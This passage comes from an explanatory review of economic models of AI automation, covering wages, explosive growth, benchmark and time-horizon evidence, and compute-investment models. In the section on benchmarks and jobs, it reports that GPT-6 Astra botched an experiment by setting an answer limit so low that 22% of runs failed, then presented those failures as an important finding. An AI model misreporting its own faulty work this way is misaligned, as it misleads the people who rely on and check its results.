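where Φ is the share machines can do. This is a Pareto distribution, which statisticians also use for the sizes of fortunes and cities. Each tenfold increase in compute takes over the same fraction of the remaining tasks, so some always remain. When λ is small, the distribution has a thick tail, meaning that many tasks lie far above the boundary. Machines take over a fraction λg of the remaining tasks each year, which is the pattern that Aghion and colleagues had simply assumed.

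In the second possibility, one task is the hardest that people do, and the boundary passes it on a definite date. Korinek and Suh justify this version on the grounds that the human brain has finite computing capacity. That argument seems to count against the first version too, since brains do all the work that people do. But they offer another reading of the endless tail, in which society chooses to keep some tasks for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. The tail then depends on laws and customs, and more compute will not necessarily shorten it.

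### Why wages can fall before machines do everything

The rest of the model resembles that of Aghion and colleagues, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in the main simulations. Labor is scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as each human task has less labor than each automated task has capital. That is true when

K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

If capital is below this level, firms do better by putting some workers back on tasks that machines can also do. A worker and a unit of capital are then interchangeable, so they earn the same.

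The elasticity doesn't appear in this condition. Wages can therefore collapse if too many workers crowd into the remaining human tasks, even when those tasks are very hard to replace and are weak links that limit output.

The table uses Korinek and Suh's starting values, with machines doing 61% of tasks and 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labor. It holds capital constant to isolate the effect of automation.

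| Share of tasks machines can do | Output (start = 100) | Wage (start = 100) | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 59 | 82 | 91% |
| 61% | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 70% | 119 | 83 | 46% |
| 80% | 131 | 44 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 | 18% |

At first, the higher output raises wages. Later, workers crowd into the tasks that machines can't do, which lowers wages by more than the higher output raises them. By the time machines can do 82% of tasks, the wage has fallen by almost two-thirds. Automating the remaining 18% adds nothing to output, because the economy no longer has enough machines to use the new ability.

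### The race between automation and investment

More machines would help by raising output in the automated tasks, which makes the human tasks more valuable. But the capital needed to keep labor scarce grows about tenfold each time the share of tasks left to humans falls to a tenth of its previous level. When machines can do 90% of tasks, it takes more than 9 units of capital per unit of labor. At 99% it takes more than 99, and at 99.9% more than 999.

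Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment, the problem that Restrepo had raised with Aghion and colleagues. Korinek and Suh worked out how fast capital can grow in the long run:

(A − ρ − δ) / η = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 18% a year

Once machines can replace workers, each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year (A). Wear and tear takes away 10% of the capital (δ), and people's preference for spending now rather than later subtracts another 4% (ρ). The result is divided by two because people also dislike large differences between their present and future spending (η), so they save less than they could.

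With an endless tail of tasks, these numbers give the following long-run results.

| Remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 5% | 10% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 12% | 12% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | None, after a fall to the return on capital |

If machines take over up to 9% of the remaining tasks each year, the economy has plenty of capital and too few tasks to use it on, so faster automation raises wages. Between 9% and 18%, capital is the bottleneck, and wages grow more slowly than output, so workers' share of income shrinks toward zero. (Korinek and Suh put the labor share at 100% in this range, which conflicts with their own growth rates.) Above 18%, investment can't keep up with automation, and labor permanently stops being scarce. A tail is therefore thick enough to keep wages rising if the rate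 is below 18%.

If the difficulty of tasks has an upper limit, the wage equals the return on capital once machines can do every task, no matter how much people save or how many machines there are. Saving more can raise wages only before then.

### Four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulated four paths for the boundary, all from the same starting point. They took their dates for AGI from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, who said in 2023 that it might take 5 to 20 years.

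| Scenario | Tasks machines take over | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grows about 2% a year | Grow at nearly the same pace |
| AGI in 20 years | An equal number each year until none remain | Growth rises to 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | An equal number each year until none remain | Growth rises to 18% a year, but sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
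| Bout of automation | Many within a few years, then a slow, endless tail | Keeps growing as capital builds up | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

In the AGI scenarios, AI automates an equal number of tasks each year. That number is a growing share of the tasks that remain, which puts increasing pressure on investment. The share is 5% with 20 years to go, 10% with ten and 20% with five. Capital can't keep up with 20%. The five-year scenario starts at that rate, so investment is behind from the beginning.

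After wages collapse, workers earn 36% of their starting wage and get no further raises, while output grows nine times as fast as in the business-as-usual scenario. The scenario with a bout of automation is less harsh in the long run because machines still can't do some tasks. Wages collapse as machines take over the easy tasks, but investment continues after automation slows down, and eventually there is enough capital to make labor scarce again.

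Growth of 18% is below the 30% usually considered explosive, and it depends heavily on how productive machines are. If each unit of capital produced 0.3 units of output a year instead of 0.5, the same formula would give 8%. The simulations also assume that firms automate a task as soon as a machine can do it, and that existing capital moves to that task immediately.

Several of Korinek and Suh's other results change when they relax their assumptions. In one version, a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, receives 10% of income. The limited supply holds back investment, so even in the business-as-usual scenario wages peak after about ten years, and labor stops being scarce after 25 years. A thick tail of human tasks is not enough to protect wages in this version.

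In another version, AI also speeds up research, and technology improves faster and faster. Wages can then grow rapidly even after a collapse, because a worker who is interchangeable with a machine still benefits when both become more productive. In a third version, workers have different skills, and the boundary passes some workers before others. A shrinking group at the top earns more and more, while everyone else's pay falls to what capital earns.

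### Planning for several futures

None of the four scenarios comes with a probability. Korinek explained this approach in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). Expert opinion about AGI had changed greatly in a few years. In the 2010s, the median estimate among AI researchers put AGI in the second half of this century, while by early 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI expected it in about five years. Hinton gave his range "without much confidence". Korinek compared the situation with nuclear power, which the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed as "moonshine" in 1933, twelve years before the first atomic bombs.

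Korinek argued that, with this much uncertainty, economists should examine how each policy would work in several scenarios instead of choosing the best policy for one forecast. He said they should also watch four areas for signs of which scenario is coming true: research breakthroughs, especially any that automate AI research; the abilities of new AI products; the use of AI at work; and financial markets, where expectations of AGI could raise AI investment, stock prices and interest rates.

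A government that slows automation to protect wages could lower them if it prepares for the wrong scenario. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government that cared only about wages would let automation run freely for about 14 years and then limit it to 9% of the remaining tasks a year. Wages would keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy would give up a growing share of its potential output, and eventually nearly all of it. In the business-as-usual scenario, automation is far below 9% a year, and slowing it would reduce both wages and output.

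This is a good argument for considering several futures, but to decide how much to spend on each, a government also needs some idea of how likely they are. Economists who take the fast scenarios seriously usually point to measurements of AI progress.

### How fast the boundary is moving

Korinek's evidence in 2024 was mainly about compute. Over the previous decade, the compute used to train leading AI models had quadrupled every year. Chips were getting better, but most of the growth came from AI companies nearly tripling their spending on compute each year. Better algorithms also let models get about 2.5 times as much out of the same compute every year. Together, the added compute and better algorithms increased effective compute about tenfold a year.

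If the boundary in Korinek and Suh's model moves with effective compute, wages keep rising in the long run only when each tenfold increase in compute automates less than about a sixth of the remaining tasks. The business-as-usual scenario assumes 1%. Measurements of compute show how fast the boundary rises but not how many tasks it passes, so they cannot distinguish between these cases. Korinek and Suh assume the distribution of tasks. They also define a task's difficulty by the compute a model needs to do it, which differs from the compute that companies use to train the model.

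Growth in computing capacity has slowed since 2023 but remains fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reported that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. This figure covers all AI chips, so it is not directly comparable with Korinek's figure for the largest training runs. Those runs can grow faster if companies devote more of their chips to a single model.

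AI is also getting cheaper to use. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Roodman found that the cost of reaching the same score on five benchmarks (standard tests) in math, science and games of skill had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that pace, a task that cost $1,000 in computing would cost about $6 two years later. This is a strong reason to doubt estimates that hold the cost of automation at its 2023 level for a decade, although computing is only part of what a firm pays to use AI.

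METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures progress by how long tasks take people. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records their times, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

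In its January update, METR (2026) estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes and that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. The rate of growth depends on the starting date.

| Models included | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |

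These figures are imprecise. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about 3 to 12 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. When METR changed the set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new set soon became too easy to measure later models well. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

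Epoch AI's broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. According to Bogaart and colleagues, scores had been rising faster since late 2024, when companies began to release models that reason step by step before answering, and the new record was above that faster trend.

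Some observers saw the record as a sign that AI was speeding up its own development. Bogaart and colleagues cautioned that it was only one data point. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested instead that Anthropic had adopted the same training methods as OpenAI, but later, and then taken the lead. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Because these changes came at different times, the industry could appear to have sped up twice even though each company did so only once.

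An overall score also hides differences between kinds of work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for math but 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Korinek and Suh's single boundary can't represent this, because in their model a machine that can do a hard task can also do all the easier ones.

### From benchmarks to jobs

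Most of these tests are well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check. METR gives three reasons why an agent with an eight-hour horizon could not take over ordinary jobs. The people it timed were new to each task, and someone who knows the project would often be much faster. The tasks come mainly from computing, and horizons vary widely between fields. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

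Epoch AI tried a more direct test by giving models some of its employees' regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. It held the results to the same standards as its staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

A score of 65% does not mean that AI could do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Only someone who knows the work well would catch a mistake like that, so the firm still needs the employee and saves only part of the employee's time.

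The next generation of models did not change this result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's everyday work in November. None met the standard for employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index. Epoch is one small employer with unusual work, but much of that work is research, coding and data analysis, which should suit AI better than most jobs do.

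Results on freelance work are similar, though they are improving rapidly. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, measures how often an AI system completes a commissioned project at least as well as the professional who did it. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on about 4% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8% and Claude Fable 5 on 16%. These systems would still have disappointed most clients, but the success rate nearly doubled from each model to the next.

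Low success rates can also rise quickly. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Until a model reaches the required quality, somebody has to check and repair its drafts. After that, the employer can hand over the task. This threshold resembles the boundary in Korinek and Suh's model, and it means steady progress on benchmarks could have little economic effect for years and then a large one. It also makes the timing hard to predict, since a score of 65% doesn't measure how difficult the remaining 35% will be.

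Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares projections of METR's time horizon with figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes inside those companies. At a success rate of 80%, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections rely on scores from Epoch's index, so some of the gap may come from converting those scores rather than from the difference between tests and real work.

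A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 15 to 22 months at the rates METR measured for recent models. That delay is short compared with the 20 years in Korinek and Suh's slower AGI scenario. This calculation assumes that AI improves as fast at real work as it does on tests, but Naam found that the horizon for work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than projected between June and October 2026. His finding covers only four months at one company, but if the pattern continues, the boundary is moving more slowly than the benchmarks suggest, and the delay will be much longer than two years.

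## Growth when AI workers can be produced like machines

The supply of workers has long limited growth, because firms can buy more machines but not more people, and a new worker takes about twenty years to grow up. If AI becomes able to do all work, this limit disappears. To add an AI worker, meaning an AI system that does the work of a person, a firm only has to buy chips and electricity and copy the software. The workforce can then grow as fast as the economy can pay for it. Depending mainly on what an AI worker costs, growth could stay ordinary or become fast enough to double output every two or three years.

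### Output proportional to capital

With the standard production function and a capital share of one-third, doubling the machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 26%. Each extra machine adds less than the one before because there are fewer people to work with it, so saving alone can't keep an ordinary economy growing. If capital can also do the work of people, doubling it doubles the workforce too, and output doubles:

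Y = A · K

K now includes AI workers, and A is how much output each dollar of capital produces in a year. People save and invest a fraction s of output, while a fraction δ of the capital wears out:

change in K = s·Y − δ·K = (s·A − δ)·K

Capital therefore grows at the rate sA − δ, and output grows at that rate plus any growth in A:

growth of output = sA − δ + growth of A

Suppose people save 25% of output, each dollar of capital produces 33 cents a year, and 5% of capital wears out each year. If A stays constant, growth is 8.3% − 5% = 3.3% a year. Full automation alone is therefore not enough for explosive growth. To reach 30% growth with the same saving and wear, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.40 a year.

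In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI put American output in 2019 at about $20 trillion and the capital stock at about $70 trillion, or 29 cents of output per dollar of capital. At that ratio, the formula gives growth of only 2.1%. Korinek and Suh got 18% because they assumed 50 cents and because people in their model eventually save 56% of output.

In the textbook model, a single improvement in technology raises output, and growth then returns to its old rate. Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that in this economy the improvement raises growth permanently, because capital can reproduce itself faster. Doubling A from 33 to 67 cents would raise growth from 3.3% to 11.7%. Centuries of invention have not accelerated growth in the leading economies in this way, which Trammell takes as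 evidence that labor has been a bottleneck until now.

### What an AI worker costs

A also rises when AI workers get cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu started from a production function in which labor's share is 70%, and let firms buy AI workers for c dollars each. In the long run the economy grows fastest if 70% of investment goes to AI workers and 30% to other capital. Output is then proportional to total capital again, and with American figures from 2019

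A ≈ 1,262 / c^0.7

Each halving of the price raises A by 62%. The table uses the same saving rate and wear as the illustration above.

| Price of an AI worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| $130,000 | $0.33 | 3.3% |
| $50,000 | $0.65 | 11% |
| $15,000 | $1.51 | 33% |
| $5,000 | $3.25 | 76% |

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the leading AI chips needed to run one AI worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. They assumed software as efficient as the human brain, which their best guess put at 10^15 operations a second. If the brain performs ten times as many, they considered explosive growth unlikely at those prices.

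The estimate is too low because of a mistake with units. It divides the cost of a chip and its electricity by all the work the chip does in three years, so $15,000 pays for one year of work. The growth model treats the same $15,000 as the full price of a worker who lasts much longer. An AI worker that lasts three years would cost about $45,000, and with a saving rate of 25% the economy could barely replace the ones that wore out. The price would have to fall to about $9,000 for growth to reach 30%. That would take about six years if prices halved every 2.5 years, the pace Erdil and Besiroglu cite for hardware. Correcting the mistake therefore mainly delays the predicted growth rather than ruling it out.

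The cost of robots could matter more. The $15,000 covers only computing, and Erdil and Besiroglu note that an industrial robot for a job like spot welding costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed a robot at that price, growth would be about 4%, even if the robots lasted as long as ordinary equipment. Erdil and Besiroglu expect mass production to make robots cheaper but don't estimate by how much.

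Computing prices are also hard to interpret. In a June 2026 interview, Patel said that an H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier because better models had made each chip more useful. Yet according to Roodman, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen about 13-fold a year. An AI worker gets cheaper if software improves faster than chip rents rise, so neither figure alone shows how its cost is changing.

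### The case for explosive growth and nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu give two other reasons to expect explosive growth. The first is that AI workers can do research, which improves technology and pays for more AI workers. The second is a one-time jump in output. If people keep a tenth of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, unlimited machines for the rest would raise output a hundredfold. Growth would average more than 30% a year if this took less than about 18 years. But the jump would need a huge number of machines, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

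They then judged how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Their reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Countries that hold back give up too much wealth and military power | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or equipment runs short | Output can first grow about a hundredfold | 10–33% |
| Automation is slow | It should take 40 years at most, and the last tasks add the most output | 10–33% |
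| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | Output can still rise greatly if people keep some tasks | 10–33% |
| Statistics miss the gains | Past estimates of GDP have shown little bias | 10–33% |
| New ideas become much harder to find | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas | 1–10% |
| People prefer human service | They would have to insist on it for a large part of what they buy | 1–10% |
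| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them let firms produce workers | 1–10% |
| Physical laws limit output | The economy is still far from those limits | 1–10% |

They discuss regulation using the example of Britain, which tried to keep its industrial technology at home from the 1780s to the 1840s by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machines. People smuggled out both workers and machines, and Britain gave up the bans. They expect controls on AI to resemble those on nuclear weapons more than those on nuclear power. The controls on weapons slowed their spread without stopping it, whereas countries could reject nuclear power while giving up much less.

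The reply about land and energy might hold only for the start of explosive growth, unless technology reduces how much land and energy each unit of output needs. Buildings and roads cover about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, and the Earth receives roughly a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use. That leaves room for output to grow perhaps a hundredfold, which would take less than 18 years at 30% a year.

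Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that, if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth is "about as likely as not", which they define as a probability of 33–66%. They called anything below 20% unreasonably low. If the nine objections were independent, their own ranges would put the chance that none of them holds between 9% and 57%. Their actual estimate is higher because they expect that if one objection fails, the others are more likely to fail too. For example, if huge numbers of intelligent machines are very good at solving problems, they will find ways around several obstacles at once. This argument is reasonable, but they do not measure how strongly the objections are connected, and a good part of their confidence depends on it.

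### Restrepo's economy without necessary workers

Fast growth in output does not determine what people would earn. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models the long run of an economy that has AGI and keeps adding compute. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn compute into any kind of useful work. Every task can then be done with a finite amount of compute, although some tasks may need so much that nobody uses compute for them. A machine therapist, for example, might need an enormous amount to make up for the lack of a human touch.

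Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand for output to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its value rises without limit. His examples include growing food, producing energy and advancing science. Supplementary work is also valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests hospitality, literature, design and perhaps academic economics as examples.

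AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people grew food, everything else would become plentiful as compute expanded, and food would become increasingly expensive until it was worth using compute for farming. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, because its value never rises enough to justify using compute.

In the simplest case, all work is bottleneck work and all workers have the same skills. Output becomes

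Y = v · (Q + q·L)

where Q is the total amount of compute, q is the compute needed to replace one worker, L is the number of workers and v is what a unit of compute produces. People and compute used to multiply each other's contribution, and now they simply add up. Three results follow:

- Output eventually grows at the same rate as compute.
- A worker earns v·q, the value of the compute that could do the same job. Someone with supplementary work earns less than that, or a machine would take over.
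- Labor's share of income is qL / (Q + qL), which falls toward zero as compute grows.

Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 operations a second for all existing computers and 10^15 to 10^18 for one human brain. By these estimates, the world's eight billion people have thousands to millions of times as much computing power as its computers. If AGI existed and compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace for new AI chips, computers would match the total computing power of human brains in 10 to 17 years. Labor's share of income would then be 50%, and it would fall to 1% five years later.

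Restrepo treats the growth of compute as given, so he explains why output would keep pace with compute but not how fast both would grow. Compute has grown much faster than the economy because companies have spent more on it every year. That growth can't continue at the same pace once compute takes up most investment. From then on, saving and chip prices limit how fast the economy can add compute, as in the Y = AK model.

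### Why total wages might not fall

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't lose from AGI. If 1% of them moved to a zone without AI and worked exactly as before, they would produce 1% of what the whole workforce earned before AGI. In a competitive economy, people already work where they add the most, so the move can't raise total output. That means the workers must already earn at least as much outside the zone. The argument covers only workers' total earnings, so some people can still lose.

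The argument requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that a zone needing land or energy would have to compete with the AI economy for them. The same is true of ordinary equipment, so the exception is much larger. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the average American worker in 2019 used about $390,000 of capital and earned about $78,000. Workers in the zone would have to rent that equipment at the new, much higher return on capital.

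In their growth model, cheaper AI workers mean faster growth but lower pay, because nobody would pay a person more than an AI worker brings in. If an AI worker costs $130,000, the long-run wage would be about $43,000. At $15,000, the wage would be about $23,000, because it would be profitable to give each worker, human or AI, only about $6,400 of equipment. Better technology could restore the old wage, but with productivity growing 5% a year, that would take about 25 years.

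In a separate essay, Trammell compares the arrival of robots with a rise in population. If equipment grows along with the workforce, each worker has as much to work with as before, and wages don't change. Wages fall if robots are cheap compared with the equipment a worker uses, and rise if robots are expensive. They also rise if people and machines continue to complement each other even slightly, unless firms move equipment away from human workers to production that needs no people. Economic theory therefore doesn't settle whether wages rise or fall, though labor's share of income falls in almost every model.

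### Could wages fall below subsistence?

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett (2025) put the chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years.

His argument adds land to the production function:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c, with a + b + c = 1

W is land, or any other resource that investment can't increase. If workers and capital both multiply while land stays the same, each worker has less land and produces less. Before the Industrial Revolution, this kept most people poor, but wages could not stay below subsistence for long because people died and labor became scarce again. With AI workers, wages can stay below human subsistence, because AI workers need only electricity and may do more work with it than a person does with food.

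Technology can offset the crowding, and Barnett expects it to for many years, but he argues that it can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When technology stops improving, the growing number of AI workers will push wages down.

How far wages fall depends on land's share of income. If the share is 5%, a thousandfold increase in workers and capital lowers wages by 29%, which a 41% improvement in technology would undo. If the share is 20%, the same increase lowers wages by 75%. Natural resources earn a small share today, so Trammell considers the effect weak for now. The share could rise a lot if land and energy are hard to replace, as oil's share did in the 1970s.

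This makes Barnett's case stronger for the distant future than for the next 20 years. For the near term, his case relies mainly on firms adding AI workers faster than they add railroads, factories and other equipment. That could lower wages sharply, but they would have to fall a long way to reach subsistence. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, an AI worker would have to cost less than a dollar before the long-run wage fell to $1,000 a year.

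### Comparative advantage and human service

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, makes a more hopeful argument. Suppose an hour of medical appointments is worth $1,000 if AI does it and $200 if a human doctor does. If the same compute could earn $2,000 in electrical engineering, society does better to use the compute there and leave medicine to the doctor. People keep the work in which they are least inferior to machines, which economists call their comparative advantage. Smith expects the best uses of AI to grow more valuable without limit as society gets richer, which would leave more work for people.

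Barnett replies that comparative advantage guarantees people something to do but not a decent wage for it. Restrepo's model also contradicts the last step of Smith's argument, because the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant once compute can expand all bottleneck work. However, Smith and Barnett agree more than their titles suggest. Smith's argument requires a limit on AI that doesn't apply to people, such as a shortage of chips. He accepts that people could become unable to afford food if AI competes with them for the same energy and land, and he favors limits on data centers to prevent this.

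People might also pay for human work because a human does it. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, described an experiment on this in the interview with Patel. Participants offered much more for a one-of-a-kind art print if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell sharply, while the price of the AI print stayed the same. Imas thinks many jobs could survive because people value human involvement, such as a doctor's job if machines did everything except explain the diagnosis.

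Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a mild preference of this kind could keep labor's share high. Suppose a person's well-being is

10·(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is machine-made goods and L is human services. Machines can provide ten times as much well-being as people can. But with one unit of human service and one of machine-made goods, people spend 9% of their money on human service. With five units of machine-made goods they spend 52%, and with ten units 99%. They have so many machine-made goods by then that another one is worth almost nothing.

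Forethought nevertheless expects labor's share to keep falling, because machines will also invent new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, unable to foresee cars and smartphones, could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Human service also takes up the customer's time, which becomes more valuable as the alternatives improve. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of GDP, so demand for human service would have to grow enormously to support most workers. The experiment with art prints shows that people value human work, but not that they will still prefer it once new goods are invented.

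### Who owns the machines

Low wages would not necessarily cause poverty, because people can also live on dividends, rent and government payments. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while living standards rise. They compare humanity's future with Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive generous pensions. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in this forecast.

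Their main evidence that governments would share the wealth is that rich countries have raised social spending from less than 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to 15–35% today. But governments made those choices while their economies depended on workers, unlike the economy in Restrepo's model. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income from the gains or treating compute as a public resource, like land.

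Without such policies, the distribution of wealth would determine who benefits. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% own no stocks. In today's economy, when the rich save, capital becomes more plentiful, which lowers its return and raises wages. Trammell argues that this correction stops working once capital can replace labor, so the families that save most and invest best keep getting richer relative to everyone else. He therefore considers a steep worldwide tax on capital almost the only way to contain inequality.

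Poor countries would face a harder problem. Since about 1950 they have grown faster than rich ones on average, largely by importing equipment that made their plentiful labor more productive. Once production no longer required that labor, a country's income would depend mostly on the capital and natural resources it owned. Barnett and his co-authors' reassurance about people who own almost nothing applies only to citizens of rich democracies.

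## Models that join AI development to the whole economy

The growth models described so far take some part of AI's progress as given, such as the growth of compute or the price of an AI worker. But companies buy chips and hire researchers because they expect AI to earn money, and the more it earns, the more they can spend on improving it. Some researchers have therefore built models in which AI progress and economic growth depend on each other.

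Tom Davidson built one such model in 2023 to estimate how quickly AGI would follow AI that is merely very useful. In 2025 Epoch AI released a larger one called GATE, which also calculates how much people invest in AI. With GATE's default settings, world output grows 23% in 2027. Epoch's researchers consider that extremely unlikely, but the calculation shows which assumptions lead to such fast growth.

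### Davidson's distance and speed

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He counted as cognitive any task that a person does with the brain or could do remotely, and weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. At the 20% mark, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world GDP.

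Davidson treated the problem as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) needed to train the more capable AI. His best guess was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 operations, 10,000 times the 10^32 needed to reach the 20% mark. He thought the true ratio could be anywhere from 10 to 10^8.

The evidence for this ratio is thin. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which gives a ratio of about 100,000. A comparison with human brains suggests a much smaller ratio. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher, so someone with a brain ten times as large might score 120 points higher. That increase in size would take only about 100 times as much training compute. Davidson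 called this extrapolation heroic.

The speed of the transition depends on the quality of algorithms, the computing power a dollar buys, and the money spent on the largest training run. Davidson expected effective compute to grow about fivefold a year at first, while companies moved more of the world's chips into a single run, and about 2.5-fold a year after that. At these rates the transition takes eight years, an estimate he then refined in several steps.

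| Method | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple division of distance by speed | 8 |
| Full model, without help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, with AI speeding up research and growth | 5 |
| Median of many simulations with different inputs | 3 |

The largest change comes from AI's help with research. If AI does half of all research tasks, researchers can focus on the other half and get twice as much done. With unlimited AI workers on the automated half, Davidson's formula gives a gain of up to eightfold. The median of the simulations is lower still, partly because they include cases in which AGI needs little compute, so less additional compute is needed to reach it. Davidson's personal median was also three years, but he gave a 10% chance to less than four months and another 10% to more than 20 years.

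The model's median date for AGI was 2043. An earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, based on comparisons with the human brain and evolution, gave 2053 with the same assumptions about the compute AGI would need. Most of the difference comes from the model's feedback loop, in which AI that falls short of AGI speeds up research and helps fund more chips.

Davidson chose the rules for investment himself, and no one in his model weighs whether the money is well spent. Once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, companies "wake up" and research spending on chips starts to grow 17% a year, a rate he based partly on American defense and space research after the Second World War. The model's results could be very different if spending responded to how much AI is worth.

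### GATE turns money into computing power

Epoch AI had programmed Davidson's model and run its simulations. Two years later, Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) presented Epoch's own model, *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which treats investment as a choice. Investment buys chips and research, which produce effective compute. More compute lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment.

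The stock of chips, Q, is the number of operations they can perform in a year. It changes according to

change in Q = H·I − 0.3·Q

where H is the yearly operations that a dollar of hardware provides, and I is the money that ends up as working chips. The second term allows for 30% of the stock wearing out or becoming obsolete each year.

Buying chips in a hurry costs extra, because a chip factory takes about two years to build and the machines inside it are hard to make. With the default values in Epoch AI's documentation, the full cost of a year's purchases is

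cost = Q / (8·H) · [ (1 + 2n)^4 − 1 ]

where n is the number of new chips as a multiple of the existing stock. The model starts in 2025 with 10^28 operations a year and 10^18 per dollar. Doubling the stock would therefore cost $10 billion at ordinary prices but $100 billion if all the chips had to arrive within a year. Spending $200 billion, about what the major AI companies spent in 2024, buys 1.3 times the existing stock. Spending $25 trillion, or 125 times as much, buys only 5.5 times the stock.

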